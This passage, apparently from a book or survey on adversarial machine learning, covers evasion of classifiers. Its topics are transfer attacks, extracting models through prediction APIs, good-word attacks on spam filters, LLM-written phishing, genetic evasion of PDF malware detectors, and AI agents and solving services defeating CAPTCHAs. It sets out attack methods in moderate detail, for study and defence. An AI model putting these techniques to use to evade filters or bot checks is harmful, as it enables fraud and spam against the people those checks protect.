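Any wrong label counted as a success in these tests. A service with thousands of labels has many boundaries near each image, so the results are weaker evidence about a system that only accepts or rejects. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing one particular label is harder. Their attacker also needs about 20 queries for every new image, whereas Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to build a surrogate that could produce any number of altered digits.

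Transfer is still unreliable. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and compared them under the same conditions. One basic method, which follows the surrogate's gradient in many small steps, fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled a model of broadly similar design 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which processes images quite differently, only 7.5% of the time. A cruder version that took a single large step fooled the surrogate on just 49.2% of images, but it fooled the other two models more often than the small steps did, at 54.6% and 11.9%. The small steps had apparently exploited quirks of the surrogate that the other models didn't share. A more refined method fooled the transformer on 46.3% of images.

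Results differ as widely among newer models that can describe a picture in words. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compares attacks that try to make such a model report a chosen subject that isn't in the picture. Methods that prepared the image using only surrogates sent no queries to the target, while a query-based method used about 800 per image. When each pixel could change by up to 16 of its 255 brightness steps, one surrogate-only method succeeded 96% of the time against one target and 9% against another. With a limit of 4 steps, the rates fell to 18% and 2%.

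An attacker can combine the two approaches by using a surrogate to choose a promising direction and a few queries to correct it. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing number of such hybrids. They work less well when the surrogate's design differs greatly from the target's.

Unreliable transfer is a problem for the operator too. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test a model against every possible altered input, so the risk can't be fully measured. They suggest testing with some surrogates that closely resemble the operator's model and some that don't, since a model that resists attacks built on one surrogate may still fail against attacks built on another.

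### What each answer gives away

A numerical score tells an attacker the most. Consider logistic regression, a common type of classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β

Each query gives one equation in the unknown weights w and the constant β. A rule with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to recover it. For two features, suppose the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.12. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are about 0, 1 and −2, so β = 0, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. Tramèr and colleagues introduced this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), when most commercial prediction services returned such scores. Scores also help against models that cannot be solved this way, because the attacker can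 see whether each change brought the input closer to the desired result. Šrndić and Laskov criticised PDFrate for returning a percentage when a user only needed a decision.

A yes-or-no answer reveals much less per query than a confidence score. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries when the scores were hidden, but they could still copy the models.

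Researchers disagree about how far label-only copying extends to deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of calculation. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) gave a way to recover a network's internal settings from labels alone, with effort that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argued that a single unit that is almost always active can block the method, and that finding an input that makes such a unit inactive gets exponentially harder with depth. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sped up one slow step of the extraction by several orders of magnitude, but demonstrated this on small networks. An evader rarely needs an exact copy, as the 67% surrogate showed.

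Delaying the answer slows a search in which each query depends on the last result. If every decision takes a day, the seven-query search takes a week. But an attacker with several accounts can submit readings of 10, 20 and so on up to 90 on the first day, then nine readings within the ten-unit range that contains the threshold on the second. That finds it to within one unit in two days, with 18 queries instead of seven. Delay hinders the attacker more when the operator judges an account on a month of activity, because the attacker can't tell which action caused the ban. Limits on the number of queries make both kinds of search harder.

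Some systems don't reveal their decisions. A spam filter can delete a message without telling the sender, but Lowd and Meek describe a spammer who gets around this by opening an account with the same email provider and checking which messages arrive. Withholding decisions works better when the attacker can't also be a customer. Even then, the attacker can prepare an input on a surrogate and submit only the finished version, so the operator doesn't see a series of failed attempts.

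The attacker then has to guess how well the attack will work. When Šrndić and Laskov used PDFrate's algorithm but different training files, their copy gave the disguised files a median score of about 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%.

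## Disguising spam and malicious files

Disguised spam must still advertise something and disguised malicious files must still run, so attackers keep the parts needed for that and change the rest. They either hide features that the classifier associates with bad inputs or add features that it associates with good ones. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that spammers had only these two ways past a popular family of statistical filters, and that neither was working yet. His own filter still caught more than 99.7% of his spam.

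### A filter that adds up words

The filters Graham had in mind use a method called naive Bayes, which compares how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, show that the calculation comes down to a sum:

score = ln(P(spam) / P(legit)) + Σ ln(P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legit))

P(spam) and P(legit) are the shares of all mail that are spam and legitimate, and P(wᵢ | spam) is the share of spam that contains the word wᵢ. A word found in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to the score, and a word four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam subtracts the same amount. A high score here means spam, whereas in the earlier toy filter it meant legitimate mail.

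Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 0, and a spammer's message scores +6. The filter estimates the odds that it is spam at e⁶ to 1, or about 400 to 1. The spammer leaves the sales pitch unchanged but adds innocent words that are each about 1.65 times as common in ordinary mail as in spam, so each lowers the score by 0.5. Thirteen of these words bring the score down to −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% chance of spam, and the filter lets the message through.

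The filter is called "naive" because it assumes that each word is separate evidence. It therefore gives the thirteen words full weight even if they are lumped together at the bottom of the message and are unrelated to the rest of it.

### Finding the good words

The spammer first has to find words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) quotes Graham's argument that this is hopeless, because the most innocent words, such as the names of someone's friends or the terms they use at work, differ for every recipient. In 2004, Graham-Cumming had added random words to a short spam message and tested the altered versions on POPFile, a filter he wrote. Only 0.04% of them got through.

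Graham-Cumming then gave the imaginary spammer feedback. Each message carried a remote image that let the sender see when it had been received, and he trained a second naive Bayes classifier on the added words in the messages that arrived. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam through, apparently including "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that he had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott, and noted that the words wouldn't help spam reach anyone else. A mail program that refuses to load remote images would have prevented the attack.

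Graham's argument depends on each user having a personal filter. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on mail from many Hotmail users, so one list of good words would work for spam sent to any user. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is a form of logistic regression, and estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

Adding random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam, because many spammers had already tried them. The most common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses were words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam, which a spammer can find by comparing public collections of text. The right collection depended on the filter. With a list based on old Reuters news articles, it took only 112 words against a naive Bayes filter but 735 against a maximum entropy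 filter.

Spammers who could send test messages did much better. They started with a message that the filter only just blocked and added one dictionary word at a time. Any word that got the message accepted was a good word. With many more test messages, they could also find the strongest good words.

| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
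| Best guess, no queries | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but nine words were enough to get spam past it. It gave more weight to individual words, so a spammer who found the right ones needed fewer of them. When Lowd and Meek forced it to use smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

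Both filters ran at a threshold that blocked 10% of legitimate mail, although some of that 10% was spam that users had mislabelled. This threshold seems far too strict for a real service, but it does not explain the attacks' success, because a more lenient setting of 5% made the filters easier to evade. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million advertisements delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

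### Misspellings and pictures

A spammer can hide bad words instead of adding good ones. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* gives "V1agra" and "V i a g r a" as spellings that most people can read but a basic word-blocker might miss. Graham-Cumming's *Novelty, Trends and Questions* showed in 2004 that spammers also used page layout to assemble words from fragments, so the reader saw a whole word that was split up in the message's code.

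A misspelling helps a spammer only until the filter learns it. Suppose the correct spelling of a drug's name appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of ordinary mail, because patients and doctors write about it too. Its weight, the log of the ratio of those rates, is ln 50, or 3.9. If a misspelled version appears in 1% of spam but only 0.001% of ordinary mail, its weight is ln 1,000, or 6.9. The misspelling is then stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, so the spammer has to invent another.

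A spammer can hide all the words of an advertisement by putting them in a picture. A filter that reads only text can then score only the headers and any innocent words the spammer puts around the picture. To read the advertisement itself, the filter's operator has to run software that recognises letters in images, which takes more computing than counting words.

QR codes hide links in a similar way, by encoding the address in a pattern of squares that the recipient's phone decodes. Barracuda, which sells email security, analysed 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 and found QR codes in 70% of malicious PDFs, according to SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally*.

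### Retraining and sender reputation

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found that only frequent retraining was effective. They wrote that looking for lists of unrelated words would not work for long, because a spammer could turn the list into plausible sentences, perhaps with a language model. Adding random errors to the filter's answers would only make the spammer send more tests. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had modelled spam filtering as a game and adjusted the filter in anticipation of attacks. Lowd and Meek doubted that this would work against spammers with imperfect knowledge.

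To test whether retraining would help, researchers added up to 100 good words to each spam message, drawn from lists of 1,000. The original naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. The researchers retrained both filters with 5,000 newer messages, including disguised spam, and gave these extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much disguised spam as they had blocked undisguised spam before the attack.

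That is a strong result, but the test used the same kind of attack the filters had just been retrained on. A spammer could query the new filter and build a new list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can search.

Retraining needs fresh labels, which a large email service can get from its users. Volunteers supplied the Hotmail labels by marking messages as spam or legitimate. A filter that retrains on its own decisions instead can be poisoned, though Graham-Cumming found that one such attack needed many messages. He sent a self-training filter 341,700 junk messages, each containing one random eight-letter word, to dilute its data on spam. This got 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, with nearly 3,400 junk messages sent for each one. The operator could stop the attack by deleting rarely seen words from the filter's memory.

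Sender reputation filters use the record of the address or network a message comes from, which is harder to change than the message's words. Facebook's layered defences similarly turned from phishers' wording to their network addresses. A new address has no good record, and an address that sends a lot of spam soon gets a bad one.

A spammer can get around this by hijacking an account that already has a good reputation. Such accounts seem to be in large supply, since Barracuda reports that 34% of companies suffer at least one account takeover a month. According to IT Voice's report on the same research, attackers use these accounts to send convincing messages from genuine inboxes.

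### Spam written by language models

Language models have made it easy to reword a message. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They ran three detectors of machine-written text and checked the results against emails from before ChatGPT's launch, when almost nobody could have used such a model. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier. Attackers used the models to polish their English and to produce several versions of the same message.

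These figures measure how common machine-written spam is among the emails that Barracuda detected, so they can't be used to judge whether it evades filters better than human-written spam. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Shein that the trend was nothing to worry about as long as the spam remained text (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, 2025).

A language model can replace every suspicious phrase in a message and still produce natural sentences, without the heap of unrelated words that gave away older attacks. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which filters based on keywords, sender reputation or metadata did significantly worse on messages that a model had reworded. That result is plausible for keyword filters, but rewording a message doesn't change the sender's record, so reputation should still help when that record is bad.

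Criminals have also automated the search for wording that gets past spam filters. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 kit that tests scam emails against filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they get through. It also removes patterns typical of machine writing. The kit uses the same kind of query attack that Lowd and Meek tested in 2005, but it rewrites the whole message instead of adding words to it.

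Phishing emails have to persuade a person as well as pass a filter, and most recent experiments measure only how well they persuade. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested different kinds of email on 101 participants. Only 12% of recipients clicked in ordinary scam messages, while 54% clicked in personalised ones, whether human experts or a language model had written them.

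*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a much larger field test, found lower click rates and a clear advantage for human writers when emails were personalised. It covered about 7,700 people at a university. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 3.9%, with no difference between human and model writers. Emails that a model personalised using web searches got clicks from 10.0%, and those that people personalised got clicks from 24.2%.

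Czybik and colleagues used freely available models on their own machines and made little effort to optimise them, so they treat their result as a lower bound. The cost, about three cents per personalised email, may be more important. Graham had relied on spammers being unable to learn which names and terms each recipient uses, but software can now look up some of them automatically.

Defenders use language models too. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and flagged no legitimate ones. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), a much smaller detector trained only on older phishing and ordinary mail scored 91% on 333 machine-written spear-phishing emails. This score, called F1, combines the share of phishing emails it caught with the share of its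 alarms that were correct. Machine-written phishing evidently still has much in common with the older kind. But these tests used fixed sets of emails, whereas the kit that Udinmwen describes keeps rewriting a message until it passes.

Some scams give a filter little to measure. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational, meaning they contained no link or attachment and just asked the recipient to reply or carry out a routine task.

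### Why files are harder to disguise than pictures

The simplest way to recognise a malicious file is to compare its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with a blocklist of hashes from known malicious files. But changing a single byte produces a different hash. Help Net Security describes security teams facing thousands of files that have different hashes but do the same thing. Learned classifiers are meant to catch such copies by measuring more general properties, such as a file's structure or the operations a program performs.

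An attacker who wants to change those properties has to avoid breaking the program. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, compare the task with altering an image. Someone can change any pixel to any other colour and still have a valid picture, but changing an arbitrary byte in a program may make it crash. Replacing an instruction to write a file with one to read a file changes what the program does.

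A small change is also harder to define for a program than for an image. A pixel can be made slightly darker, but there is no slightly different version of an operation such as writing a file. An attack that follows the gradient may produce a change such as adding a tenth of an operation, which is impossible in a real program. Some features of a program are also harder to change than others, whereas all pixels are equally easy to change. Rosenberg and colleagues note that adding text to the end of a file is much easier than adding operations to a running program.

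On the other hand, the attacker can change a file by any amount as long as the malware still works, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out. An altered photograph has to look unchanged to a person, but hardly anyone inspects the inside of a PDF, so an attacker can make the file ten times as long. Most defences with a mathematical guarantee assume small changes, so they don't apply here.

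### Evolving a PDF that passes

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) used genetic programming, which imitates natural selection, to automate the search for changes that leave malware working. The program makes 48 variants of a malicious PDF by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting components such as pages and fonts. It takes the new material from three harmless PDFs. The classifier then scores each variant.

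Random changes often break the malware, so the program also opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with a real PDF reader. If the file no longer tries to contact the same internet addresses as the original, the program discards it. It breeds the next generation from the working variants that the classifier rates most harmless. It stops when a working variant gets past the classifier, or after 20 generations. It also reuses sequences of changes that worked, or came close, on earlier files.

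Xu and colleagues attacked two classifiers. One was a copy of PDFrate, the scanner that Šrndić and Laskov had evaded two years earlier by adding content to files. The other, Hidost, checks a PDF for 6,087 structural elements, and its designers had built it to resist evasion. Xu and colleagues reported accuracies on ordinary test files of 99.76% for the PDFrate copy and 99.96% for Hidost.

The search got all 500 malicious files past each classifier. On one desktop computer, it took about six days for PDFrate (16 minutes per file) and two days for Hidost (five minutes per file). The sandbox tests took most of that time.

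Hidost's designers had tested it against what they called the strongest conceivable attack, which raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. They had considered only attacks that add content, whereas the genetic search could also delete it. But 761 of the 2,859 variants that fooled Hidost only added content, so the designers' test had missed weaknesses even to the kind of attack they had considered.

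The successful variants differed from the originals in features that had nothing to do with the attack. One file's PDFrate score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, after the search inserted ordinary pages. The most influential change was in the number of fonts, which rose from 0 to 70. Malware authors seldom include text, while almost every genuine document has some, so PDFrate had learned to treat a file without fonts as suspicious. But adding fonts doesn't stop malicious code from running. Inserting a single page got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. Hidost similarly treated missing metadata as suspicious, because ordinary software adds metadata to documents automatically and malware authors tend to leave it out.

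Variants made to fool Hidost also fooled PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, but variants made to fool PDFrate fooled Hidost for only two. Changing a file's structure enough to fool Hidost also changed the counts and sizes that PDFrate measures, while the pages and fonts added to fool PDFrate barely affected the structure that Hidost examines. Someone with a copy of Hidost could therefore have evaded PDFrate most of the time without querying it.

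The simulated attacker had the advantage of seeing exact scores and making unlimited attempts against classifiers that did not change in response. The experiment also used only 500 of nearly 11,000 files, mainly because most of the others showed no network activity in the sandbox. Hidost's near-perfect accuracy did not carry over to the candidates, as it missed 882 of 1,384 working malicious files before the search changed any of them.

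*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports a 100% success rate against the same two classifiers with much more limited feedback, so hiding the scores would not have been enough. Retraining didn't solve the problem either. In *Classifiers Under Attack*, Evans (2016) reported that a newer version of Hidost retrained on disguised files either remained fully evadable or rejected 77% of harmless files. He traced the problem to features that are "not intrinsic to malicious behavior". Gmail's scanner was also vulnerable, missing 179 of 380 disguised files in one trial.

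### Detectors that watch a program run

A detector that records what a program does avoids the problem of fonts and metadata, because the program's actions are much closer to what makes it malicious. The attacker then has to change the behaviour the detector sees while keeping the behaviour the attack needs. *Tarallo* (2025) studied this kind of evasion against current detectors that use neural networks to analyse a program's sequence of requests to the operating system.

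The researchers ran two separate tests. In the first, they altered only the recorded sequence and gave it to the classifier. In the second, they altered the malware itself, ran it again and checked whether its new behaviour escaped detection. The second test is harder to pass because the same program can behave differently each time it runs, so a disguise based on one recording may not work on the next run. The researchers therefore ran the original and altered versions five times each, which helped them tell ordinary variation from damage to the program.

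## Bots that pass tests meant for humans

Websites can detect bots by watching how visitors behave, but for most of the web's history they have given visitors a test instead. The usual test is the CAPTCHA, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. Sites use it to stop bots from opening accounts in bulk, trying stolen passwords or copying pages. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) calls the premise economic because the task should be cheap for a person and expensive for software.

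A CAPTCHA classifies visitors as human or program, mainly by their answers to a puzzle. It can falsely reject a person who can't read the puzzle's letters or falsely accept a program that can. Software keeps getting better at these puzzles while people don't, so an operator who makes them harder to keep out better software also turns away more people.

### From warped letters to invisible scores

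To pass the earliest CAPTCHAs, visitors had to type distorted letters that the software of the time couldn't read. Machine learning later made it possible for software to read them, and by 2014 automated tools could do so with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023).

Sites then asked visitors to pick out photographs with buses or fire hydrants, which worked until programs learned to recognise objects too. In 2016 a neural network solved 70.78% of the image puzzles in reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used service. Some companies then added simple logic tasks, such as rotating an object or completing a row on a bingo card. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that leading AI models now solve 80% to 90% of the bingo puzzles and all of those that ask for a particular animal. A model can solve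 the bingo puzzle in short steps, reading the grid, listing the possible swaps and clicking two squares, and can check its work as it goes.

Meanwhile, Google had started to judge the visitor as well as the answer. Version 2 of reCAPTCHA shows a box labelled "I'm not a robot", examines the browser and its history, and shows a picture puzzle only if the result is unclear. Version 3 shows no puzzle and gives each visit a score from 0.0 (suspicious) to 1.0 (probably human). The site chooses the threshold, which is 0.5 by default. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) checked about 350,000 popular landing pages and found one of four major CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of them. Version 3 accounted for 67% of these and version 2 for 25%.

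Software can learn to pass tests that score behaviour. Ousat and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which it did so in up to 97.4% and 99.6% of attempts. Many sites show a picture puzzle when the score is too low, because real people with little browsing history can score low. A bot that fails the behavioural test can then try the puzzle, which bots can also pass.

### People and bots compared in 2023

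Searles and colleagues paid 1,400 people to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds popular websites then used. They compared the results with the fastest attacks in the research literature.

| CAPTCHA | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Bots, seconds | Bots, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
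| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not measured | 5.3 | 96% |

Searles and colleagues concluded that bots can beat people on both speed and accuracy in all of these tests. The table doesn't quite support that, because the bots' time on reCAPTCHA images falls within the human range. The bots' results also come from separate papers, and the bots weren't tested on the same puzzles as the people.

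Some of the human figures understate how well people did. The accuracy for distorted text measures how often people agreed on the answer, and ignoring capitalization raises average agreement from 65% to 85%. The checkbox figure matches the share of people who got the click test without pictures, so it seems to reflect how suspicious Google was of users more than their ability to pass the test. Even with generous corrections, people are slower than bots at distorted text and no more accurate.

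The study also found that people took 26.7% longer on average when the CAPTCHA interrupted another task, in this case opening an account. Each extra year of age added about 0.09 seconds, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old. In a follow-up, 174 of 574 people gave up before the end, even though they were being paid.

### How much depends on browser history

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, trained an image classifier on about 14,000 labelled pictures covering 13 kinds of object, such as buses and bicycles. They then sent a bot to Google's demonstration page. The bot passed about 20 times from a single network address, after which Google kept serving it puzzles until the researchers stopped it at around 200. When the bot changed address between runs, it passed all 100 runs.

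That 100% counts a run as a success however many puzzles it took. Earlier researchers had reported 68% to 71%, but at least one of those figures was for single puzzles, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. The number of puzzles per pass is more informative:

| Set-up | Average puzzles per pass |
|---|---|
| Bot, changing address | 19.23 |
| Same, with the mouse moving in straight lines | 9.72 |
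| Same, with the mouse moving in curves | 8.38 |
| Same, with a real person's history and cookies | 2.71 |
| Human tester in the same browser set-up | 3.50 |

The bot used the same image classifier throughout, so the sevenfold drop came from something other than image recognition. History and cookies, which are small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, cut the count by two thirds on their own. The differences between straight and curved movement and between bot and human were too small to rule out chance. The study also had only one human tester, who mostly got a different type of puzzle.

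A person who clears cookies or avoids Google accounts presumably looks more like the bot without history, and so must solve more puzzles. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a user study of reCAPTCHA, objects to this reliance on tracking cookies. It cites a finding that an attacker could automatically create at least 63,000 valid cookies a day from one network address. It also calls reCAPTCHA a "tracking cookie farm" run for advertising profit, though solving times and cookie counts can't establish Google's motives.

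### AI agents on current puzzles

The 2024 bot needed thousands of labelled pictures and could recognise only the objects it had trained on. Newer models can look for any object named in the instructions. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran two free models on an ordinary laptop, with no special training or browser history, and passed 463 of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6%).

Marked strictly, the models got only 58% of puzzles right when the pictures were separate, and 43.5% when one photograph was cut into 16 squares. They passed far more sessions than that because a session allows repeated attempts and Google tolerates small mistakes. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

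1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 43.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, a bot has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because Google can become more suspicious as a session goes on. Successful sessions took a median of three puzzles and 57 seconds, while most failed sessions ran to the researchers' limit of 20 puzzles.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb also gave the puzzles to a general AI assistant, with instructions in plain English and no code. It solved 95.5% of the separate-picture puzzles and 50.5% of the cut-up photographs, but it averaged 38 seconds on the first kind and 84 on the second. A live session expires after about two minutes, and every failure in a small live trial was a timeout.

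Results on other puzzles vary much more. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 real puzzle types. The models solved recognition tasks about as quickly and cheaply as people, but found tasks that needed precise clicking or several steps of spatial reasoning much harder. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 20 interactive puzzle types, on which two human testers averaged 94.1% and three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model scored 11.4%, mainly because it seldom pressed the submit button. After training on such puzzles, it reached 71.7%.

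Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle makes a larger difference. In *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did best when only the final answer counted, averaging 90% on ten simulated types of puzzle. On the eight types where the test also checked the agent's actions, such as whether it had dragged a slider, its average fell from 88% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest under these rules, at 45%. But the agents had not trained against the checks, and the earlier attacks on reCAPTCHA's scores suggest that software can learn convincing movements.

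Distorted text still stops some models. *DarKnight* (2026) tested them on CAPTCHAs from dark-web sites, which combine letters, sums and Chinese characters with heavy visual noise. On the most varied set, models without extra help solved between 6% and 64%, and Claude Opus 5 stayed below 50%. On less protected sets, several models solved more than 80%. Heavy noise also makes CAPTCHAs harder for people. In the 2023 study, human readers agreed least often on masked letters.

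*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a powerful Claude model asked to pick the shape that didn't match the others. The model went over the same images so many times that the puzzle expired. One transcript isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but this one is consistent with the timeouts in the reCAPTCHA trial.

Liu and colleagues tried to design puzzles around such weaknesses. They kept only types that people solved more than 90% of the time and a strong, fast model solved less than 30%. The final 27 types include folding boxes, counting holes and following movement across several frames. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in about 31 seconds each, while the best agent solved 5.9%. More reasoning barely helped, because agents often looked at the right part of the screen and then did the wrong thing, such as pressing submit without dragging a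 piece into place.

The gap narrowed within months. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent trained to operate screens. On 15 of the 27 puzzle types, the agent's nine-billion-parameter version scored 47.6%, compared with 20.4% for the best general-purpose model. Part of the rise could come from the selection of types, which may have made the test easier. Still, the fact that current models fail certain puzzles doesn't show that the next model will fail them, and several of the models in these tests already have stronger successors.

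An operator can also use evasion against the bot, by altering the pictures slightly so that the bot's own classifier mislabels them. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2026, *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*) tested a bot that combines a fast image detector with a slower general model. Altered pictures cut the detector's accuracy to 0% but did not affect the general model, so the bot used the general model's answers as labels to retrain the detector. In a simulated year in which the operator changed the alterations every month, the bot recovered each time. A general model that was right only about 70% of the time was accurate enough for the retraining to work.

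### The price of a human solver

Attackers can pay people to solve the puzzle, so they don't need software that can. The bot forwards the CAPTCHA to a solving service, which sends back the answer or a token, a short code that the site accepts as proof of a pass. Ousat and colleagues tested seven such services, which charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 solutions, and found that the services beat the puzzle-based defences 100% of the time.

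The services mix human workers with software and don't say how much of each they use. A person who spends 20 seconds on each image puzzle takes about 5.6 hours to solve 1,000. At a price of $5.00 per 1,000, that person would earn at most 90 cents an hour, and at $0.10, less than two cents, so the cheapest offers must be mostly automated.

The market for solved CAPTCHAs limits how much protection any puzzle can give. At $5.00 per 1,000, a CAPTCHA adds half a cent to the cost of each attempt. Someone who opens 10,000 fake accounts and sells them for five cents each takes in $500 and pays at most $50 to have the CAPTCHAs solved. Making the puzzle take twice as long might double the price of solving it, but every honest visitor would also spend twice as long on it.

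The cap applies even to a puzzle that no machine can solve. In the test of new designs, the strongest agent's run cost about $3,100, and its scores are consistent with eight solved puzzles out of 135, or roughly $390 per solved puzzle. People need half a minute per puzzle, so an attacker would hire them instead. Machine solving matters economically only when it is cheaper than hiring people. The AI assistant in the reCAPTCHA study cost 15 to 27 cents per puzzle, at least 30 times the price of the most expensive service, whereas the free models that run on a laptop cost almost nothing.

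hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, argues that they still raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down. That is plausible for attacks that earn a tiny amount per attempt. Half a cent can make it unprofitable to post millions of spam comments, but it hardly matters to someone breaking into bank accounts.

The solving services did much worse against version 3 of reCAPTCHA, with an average success rate of 23%. Version 3 has no puzzle to forward, and its score depends on the visitor's browser and account. Ousat and colleagues then gave AI agents a browser with a long-standing Google account and its accumulated data. Agents that Google had previously rejected passed without retraining, and the same set-up worked for different agents. Cloudflare's Turnstile, a rival service that runs background checks, was more sensitive to how the agent controlled the browser.

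The researchers used their own test sites, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere. But an attacker can buy, build up or steal a good record, as with sender reputation in email. A site can only require signals that ordinary people have, and attackers can usually get those too.

### Proof of work, attested devices and signed agents

Proof of work replaces the puzzle with a calculation that the visitor's browser does by itself. The site sends a random number, and the browser has to find a second number such that the hash of the two together begins with, say, 20 zero bits. The browser can only do this by guessing, which takes about a million (2²⁰) tries, while the site can check the result with a single calculation. A correct answer proves that some machine did the work, but doesn't show who owns the machine.

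Suppose a laptop makes 500,000 guesses a second, so the calculation takes two seconds. An attacker needs 2,000 seconds of processor time for 1,000 visits, which costs about two cents at a rental price of four cents an hour. That is a fifth of what the cheapest solving service charges. To raise the cost to $1 per 1,000 visits, the site would have to make every honest visitor's laptop work for 90 seconds, and an old phone for much longer. Proof of work is therefore better suited to discouraging mass copying of pages than to stopping fake accounts.

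Device attestation relies on a secret key that a manufacturer builds into a phone or computer. The device uses the key to sign a statement that it is genuine and running approved software. In designs that protect privacy, the statement goes to a separate service instead of the website. The service checks it and issues an anonymous token, which the website can verify but can't trace to a particular device. An honest visitor with a recent phone notices nothing, but someone with an old device, a modified operating system or an unusual browser may be unable to use the site. Attestation also gives manufacturers some control over which devices can use the web.

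A bot can operate a genuine phone, so attestation doesn't prove that a person is using it. It does make attackers buy hardware, but the protection depends on how many tokens each device can get. If a $50 phone could get 100 tokens a day for a year, the attacker would pay about $1.37 per 1,000 tokens, which is within the range that solving services charge. A stricter limit would raise that price but also inconvenience people who visit many sites.

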